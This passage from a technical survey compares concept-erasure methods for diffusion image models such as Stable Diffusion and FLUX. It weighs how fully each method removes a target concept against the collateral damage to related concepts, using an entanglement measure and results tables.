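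| Target | Estimated κ | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | ESD | SEOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 | 83.1 | 83.0 | 98.2 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 | 72.4 | 87.4 | 82.0 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 | 71.4 | 81.1 | 97.1 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 | 67.4 | 58.0 | 64.1 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 | 63.1 | 93.5 | 84.2 |

STEREO and AdvUnlearn follow the predicted order, but ESD preserved dog's neighbors better than any other concept's. Even STEREO's slope is hard to attribute to κ, because cat's coefficient is almost three times castle's, yet STEREO did nearly as much damage to castle's neighbors as to cat's. Dog has the lowest score, but its neighbors are all dogs and should disappear in a thorough erasure. Wang and colleagues attribute the castle result to STEREO's broad suppression, which does more damage than the bound requires. That is consistent with a lower bound, but it means κ alone cannot predict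 the damage.

The trend was weaker for five other targets, tested with four methods. As κ rose from 0.37 for snake to 0.83 for car, the average share of neighbors preserved fell from 65.0% to 58.8%. Most of these neighbors are again subtypes, such as cobras for snakes and sedans for cars.

Low κ coincided with some clean erasures. In the results for individual targets, which cover seven of the thirteen methods, only castle and snake passed both thresholds with any method. SEOT, for example, erased 98.0% of castles and preserved 98.2% of their neighbors. The team therefore proposes κ as a check model owners could run before erasing anything.

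The estimate depends too much on the layer and denoising step to serve as such a check. Castle's κ is 0.27 at step 25 but 0.77 at step 10, close to cat's 0.81 and horse's 0.80. Across six layers, castle's κ ranges from 0.00 to 0.39 and horse's from 0.48 to 0.86. The ranking of the targets is more stable, but Wang and colleagues chose the middle block partly because it separates castle most clearly from the animals.

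That layer may also exaggerate the overlap between similar animals. *Revelio* (2024) found that in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a layer in the UNet's upsampling half distinguishes pet breeds best, while the middle holds coarser information.

The most precise test uses displacement, the distance that erasure moves the neighbors' activations. Wang and colleagues found that STEREO moved them by 75.9 for castle and by 233 to 257 for the four animals. If the bound held with equality, dividing κ(1 − ε) by this distance would give the same L for every target. The results are close, ranging from 0.0032 to 0.0035.

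However, the distances come from a layer in the re-expanding half of the UNet, while the coefficients come from the middle block. At the layer used for the distances, κ is 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat. With coefficients from that layer, L ranges from about 0.0015 for cat to 0.0050 for castle, so the agreement disappears.

These values of L are also about fifty times smaller than 0.174. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to probabilities leveling off near 0 and 1. Part of it must come from a difference in units, because the larger estimate uses vectors averaged over all image positions, while the displacement test keeps every position separate, which makes distances much larger. The smaller estimate isn't independent evidence, since its calculation assumes that the bound holds exactly. The larger one comes only from the original model, although the proof applies L to a comparison between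 the original and the edited model. Without a reliable L, an owner can't use the bound to predict how much disturbance an edit will cause.

Nor does displacement track visible damage. ESD moved dog's neighbors farther than castle's, by 235 compared with 128, but preserved them better.

### Cleaner erasures in other tests

On SDXL, Wang and colleagues erased three concepts with ESD.

| Target | Estimated κ | Target erased | Neighbors preserved |
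|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.65 | 99% | 90.9% |
| Castle | 0.72 | 91% | 85.0% |
| Dog | 0.92 | 77% | 77.1% |

The team presents this as a replication because neighbors suffered more as κ rose. Three concepts would fall into that order by chance one time in six. More importantly, cat and castle both passed the thresholds that no method met on average in Stable Diffusion 1.4, although other concepts cover about two thirds or more of their regions. A coefficient of 0.65 evidently doesn't rule out a clean erasure. ESD tuned only cross-attention weights here and used different settings, so the improvement may not come from the model itself. (On FLUX, the team could not obtain a meaningful κ, but ESD still damaged neighbors selectively.)

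*EMMA* avoids the problem of subtypes because its 79 objects are separate categories, so the neighbor of "cat" is "dog". MACE lowered recognition of the five most similar objects from 94.5% to 79.4%, but of random objects only from 94.4% to 91.6%. The damage therefore falls mainly on similar concepts, even when none of them is an example of the target. Still, the similar objects kept 84% of their original score, and MACE erased 98.6% of targets when prompts named them. MACE passes both thresholds on average by Wang and colleagues' measures, though many targets still appear when prompts use Wei and colleagues' descriptions.

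George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, aim their method at images instead of prompts. They train the model towards a new distribution:

new probability of an image ∝ original probability × exp(−E)

Here E is a penalty that starts only when CLIP's similarity between the image and the target's name exceeds a cutoff. If CLIP recognized horses perfectly, meeting this goal would remove the horse at the racetrack and leave the relative probabilities of donkey pictures unchanged, so the goal itself creates no tradeoff between erasure and preservation.

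In practice, *TILDE* erased four kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 97% success and kept related concepts recognizable in 72% of images. None of the eleven methods in the comparison exceeded both 90% for erasure and 80% for preservation. These are raw scores, however, and the original model's overall accuracy was only 89%. Relative to that figure, *TILDE* would preserve about 81% of related concepts, and DUO, an older method that erased 91%, would preserve about 85%. Both would then exceed the two thresholds, so whether any method passes depends partly on how researchers calculate the preservation score.

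The best evidence that entanglement causes damage comes from language models. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small models on the same Wikipedia articles. For a varying share of the training, they let articles on biology change only a small set of weights reserved for that subject. The larger that share, the more clearly the models' activations for biology separated from those for other subjects. They then used the same three methods to make each model forget biology. At equal levels of forgetting, the most entangled model lost about four times as much performance on other subjects as the most disentangled ones under two of the methods. Under the third, it lost 1.3 times as much, with overlapping margins of error.

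The changed training may have affected more than entanglement, and a subject like biology is much broader than "horse". But this experiment varied the model while keeping the data and erasure methods fixed, whereas the comparisons of castles with dogs changed both the target and its neighbors.

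## FLUX: a denoiser without a UNet

Most of the evidence so far comes from models with a UNet. FLUX, which Black Forest Labs released in 2024, and Stable Diffusion 3 use a transformer instead. In *EraseAnything*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that erasure methods designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4 transfer poorly to these models. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) still ran its main tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to save computation, and tried only three concepts on FLUX.

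### Words and image patches in one attention layer

FLUX divides the compressed image into patches and gives each patch a vector, just as each prompt token has one. Its attention layers process both sets of vectors together, so each patch's query is compared with the keys of all tokens and patches, under a single softmax. Stable Diffusion 3 also uses this method, called joint attention, as *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes. The tokens have queries too, so their vectors, which start as T5 embeddings, change from block to block as they take in information from the unfinished image.

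Suppose an image patch gives attention weight 0.1 to "horse", 0.2 to the other text tokens and 0.7 to image patches. If an edit blocks "horse", the softmax redistributes its 0.1, and about 0.078 of that goes to the image patches. Some of those patches may already show part of a horse, so blocking the word late in the network may have little effect.

Two of the survey's three claims about disentanglement still have clear counterparts in FLUX. Concepts may have their own subspaces in T5's token embeddings, although later blocks will change the vectors edited there. Attention from patches to words shows where in the image a word acts, and *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) finds that existing erasure methods for FLUX all depend on this kind of localization.

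The claim about UNet channels has only a loose counterpart in FLUX, whose blocks contain neurons but which has no feature maps that shrink and re-expand. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) erases concepts from models of this type by masking neurons. It reports no loss of overall performance, but that measure is too coarse to reveal damage to closely related concepts.

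### Overlap in T5 and CLIP

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the entanglement coefficient, also estimated it for text encoders. For T5, they averaged each prompt's token vectors, excluding padding, at three encoder blocks and at the final output. The coefficient was zero for dog, bear, horse, cat and castle at all four. With the same prompts and candidate neighbors, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.89 in the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

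They compared CLIP with a denoiser inside a single model, SDXL, using ten concepts.

| Concept | CLIP text embeddings | SDXL denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Car | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Pony, donkey, deer, cat, bear, truck | 1.00 each | 0 each |
| Castle | 0 | 0 |

CLIP's embeddings overlapped almost completely, while the denoiser appeared to separate most of the same concepts. But the denoiser's overlap scores of zero are odd, because overlap should be mutual. If 72% of the horse vectors lie close to those of other concepts, at least one of those concepts should overlap with horse. The mismatch probably arises because the estimator sets a different radius for each concept.

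T5's zeros also need careful reading, because the coefficient is zero by definition when a concept has no neighbors. At T5's final layer, the nearest concepts were sensible ones, such as puppy for dog and palace for castle, but they lay at about 1.6 to 3 times the estimator's cutoff for neighbors.

The cutoff is also relative. Each target's pool contains 14 concepts, which form 91 pairs, and the cutoff is set so that about 23 of these pairs fall below it. All of those close pairs must be between concepts other than the target, perhaps labrador and retriever. T5 evidently places the word "dog" at some distance from the names of breeds, but this doesn't show that it separates the breeds from one another.

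### Erasing dogs, cats and castles from FLUX

If T5 does separate a target from its neighbors, erasing the target should be able to spare the neighbors, unless the denoiser mixes them together again. Wang and colleagues tested this with ESD on FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX. Stable Diffusion predicts noise, while FLUX predicts a velocity, the direction of travel between noise and image. Because of this difference, Zhang and colleagues left ESD out of their FLUX comparison with Double Projections, but ESD's formula also works with velocities.

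| Erased | No longer recognized when named | Recognized from implied prompts | Neighbors preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 78.0% | 8.5% | 35.6% | 96.9% |
| Cat | 83.0% | 9.5% | 37.8% | 95.3% |
| Castle | 85.0% | 20.0% | 40.5% | 98.9% |

The neighbors lost about 60% of their original recognition rate, while the unrelated concepts lost at most 5%. For dog, part of the loss may be proper erasure, because the neighbors in the earlier tests were all dogs. This explanation is weaker for castle, whose neighbors included palaces and cathedrals. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD had preserved 83.0% of castle's neighbors.

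This suggests that entanglement can arise in the denoiser, since the damage is selective even though T5's embeddings showed no overlap. Wang and colleagues do not treat it as proof, and there are several reasons for caution:

- The T5 estimate averages over tokens, while the denoiser estimates average over image positions. The denoiser estimates also come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a different family of models.
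- FLUX also receives a summary vector of the prompt from CLIP, so some overlap could enter with the text after all.
- Inside FLUX, the overlap measure fails. It gave 1.00 for dog and 0.97 for both cat and castle, but also 0.99 for airplane compared with teapot. The average vectors for airplane and teapot were almost identical, with a cosine distance of 0.011, probably because averaging leaves mostly what all prompts have in common.

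The choice of weights may also matter. Wang and colleagues tuned the key and value matrices in all 57 of FLUX's blocks, but in the first 19, where words and patches have separate matrices, they tuned only those for the patches. Much of the edit therefore changed how parts of the image influence each other. That could affect other breeds when the target is a labrador, because a patch of labrador fur looks much like a patch of any other dog's. In Stable Diffusion, tuning weights outside cross-attention had also spread the removal of Van Gogh's style to other painters.

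ESD erased dogs about equally well from Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and FLUX (75%, 77% and 78%), while the share of neighboring concepts preserved fell from 93.5% to 77.1% to 35.6%. Newer models may be more entangled, but the models are hard to compare because the tests also used different weights, training lengths and guidance strengths.

### Which blocks carry a concept

*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* looks for concepts at a coarser level, by asking which blocks bring them into the picture. Causal tracing and LocoGen did this for UNets by changing layers and checking the image. Here the first step needs only a measurement during normal generation. For word j and patch i, a block's attention contribution is

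contribution = ‖ Σₕ aᵢⱼʰ vⱼʰ Wₒʰ ‖

where aᵢⱼʰ is the attention weight in head h, vⱼʰ is the word's value vector, and Wₒʰ is the matrix that writes the head's output. Unlike an attention map, this number reflects the word's value as well as its weight. The method averages this number over patches, prompts and starting noises, then ranks the blocks.

The team tests the ranking with a prompt swap like LocoGen's. For example, it runs FLUX once with "the Batman walking through a desert" and once with "a character walking through a desert", then copies the text vectors from the second run into the top-ranked blocks of the first.

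The tests covered 1,108 artists and 171 other concepts. Swapping the prompt in two of FLUX's 57 blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters. Places and celebrities also faded much faster than animals, which depend on information spread over more blocks. This is discouraging for the donkey problem, because there is no small set of blocks an editor could target to erase horses.

The number of blocks needed to remove a painter's style also varied. In PixArt-α, a transformer with 28 blocks, four blocks were enough for about 80% of the artists, but Picasso's style typically needed six to eight and Van Gogh's about twelve. Abstract, simple styles tended to need fewer blocks than detailed ones. An exhaustive search over windows of six adjacent blocks weakened styles slightly more than the ranking did, lowering a style-similarity score by 0.081 compared with 0.070, but the ranking was about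 28 times faster.

The team also erased 30 painters' styles from PixArt-α by fine-tuning only five blocks. This removed the styles about as well as fine-tuning the whole model and did less damage to surrounding concepts. The result supports local editing, but it doesn't show that the styles of two similar painters depend on different blocks. Van Gogh's and Monet's styles both need many blocks, so the two sets could easily overlap.

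### What erasure methods for transformers preserve

*EraseAnything* combines ESD's objective with a penalty on attention to the target's tokens. According to *FlowErase-RL* (2026), *EraseAnything* alternates this step with one that trains the model to preserve irrelevant concepts. The second step does not aim to preserve concepts closely related to the target.

*Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) requires no training. At each step of generation, it computes the difference between the velocities for the target and for a safe replacement. According to *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), it applies a correction only when the velocity for the user's prompt aligns with the target, so it resembles Semantic Surgery's combination of a detector and a subtraction. Its authors erased ten different groups of three objects from FLUX. These are averages over the groups:

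| Method | Erased objects still recognized | Other objects recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 1.9% | 61.3% |
| ESD | 23.0% | 68.5% |
| *EraseAnything* | 20.7% | 55.2% |
| *Differential Vector Erasure* | 3.4% | 72.4% |

The new method preserved other objects best. Concept Ablation, an older method that trains the model to respond to the target's name as it would to a safe replacement, erased slightly more of the target but did more damage to other objects. However, objects like churches, golf balls and gas pumps are not closely related. The comparison also lacks a score for the other objects before erasure.

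Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, checked concepts from the same category as the target. Their method trains the model's velocity for the target's name to move towards the velocity for a safe prompt and away from its own original value:

loss = max(0, distance to safe velocity − η × distance to original velocity)

It applies this only to the early steps of generation. The comparison included EraseFlow, which trains the model, when given the target's name, to follow a safe prompt's whole path from noise to image. In each cell below, the first number is how often a vision-language model still recognized the target in FLUX's images, and the second is the average recognition rate for three concepts meant to be kept. The original model scored 100% throughout.

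| Erased | Kept | ESD | UCE | EraseFlow | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Mandela, Clinton, Obama | 1 / 54.7 | 0 / 77.3 | 2 / 58.0 | 1 / 83.0 |
| Angela Merkel | Mandela, Clinton, Obama | 0 / 68.3 | 0 / 73.0 | 0 / 16.7 | 0 / 74.7 |
| Stitch | Pikachu, Naruto, Snoopy | 0 / 91.7 | 0 / 95.3 | 8 / 86.0 | 0 / 93.0 |
| Son Goku | Pikachu, Naruto, Snoopy | 2 / 70.7 | 1 / 95.3 | 2 / 67.7 | 1 / 77.0 |

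Even the best method lost about a sixth of the images of the three other politicians, including Hillary Clinton, after erasing Einstein, and about a quarter after erasing Merkel, although none of the three looks much like Einstein or Merkel.

Son Goku is the most useful case because he and Naruto are both heroes of Japanese comics. After GEM erased Goku, Naruto was recognizable in only 34% of images. The average across Naruto, Pikachu and Snoopy was 77.0%, so Pikachu and Snoopy must have averaged 98.5%. Almost all of the damage was therefore to Naruto, the character most similar to Goku. UCE removed Goku almost completely, but its average of 95.3% means that Naruto was still recognizable in at least 86% of images. Since FLUX can stop drawing Goku and still draw Naruto, most of GEM's damage here was avoidable.

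UCE's edit may be narrow, though. It works well for a character with a distinctive name, but when it was applied to nudity, 73 of 100 images from simple prompts were still explicit. The original model produced 77 and GEM produced 10. Similarly, the model might still generate Goku after UCE's edit if a prompt describes him without using his name.

Grebe and colleagues erased only Stitch from Stable Diffusion 3. EraseFlow removed him completely, but reduced recognition of Naruto to 17% and Snoopy to 13%. GEM left Stitch in 2% of images and kept Naruto at 93% and Snoopy at 82%. The team acknowledges that current tests measure damage to other concepts only coarsely and should include harmless concepts much closer to the target.

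### An extra token, and erasure after fine-tuning

*Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* (Schechter, Gal and colleagues, 2026) leaves FLUX's weights unchanged and adds an "eraser" token to its attention layers. Training adjusts the token's key until it draws attention away from the target's name, and penalizes changes in attention to any other word. During generation, the eraser token carries the value of a neutral concept, so a request for Spider-Man produces an ordinary person. In the earlier example, the 0.1 of attention on "horse" would go to the eraser token instead of spreading over the other words and the patches.

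The method's list of related concepts for tench includes other fish, such as carp, goldfish and catfish, but also looser associations, such as a freshwater lake. An average over the list could therefore hide damage to the other fish.

In UNet models, fine-tuning on new images can bring erased concepts back, even when the images seem unrelated to them. The supplement to *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* reports that this happened less reliably in FLUX, both for its own method and for the others tested. With the eraser token added to fine-tuned copies of FLUX, recognition of ten erased concepts was 19.4%, compared with about 20% for the same categories without fine-tuning.

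The test's design partly explains that result. The team trained the eraser token on the original model and reused it unchanged, so fine-tuning could not change the token itself. The new training images also showed things like celebrities, Pokémon characters and garbage trucks, and were not chosen to restore the targets. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* deliberately tried to restore erased concepts in FLUX and succeeded across categories ranging from artistic styles to celebrities.
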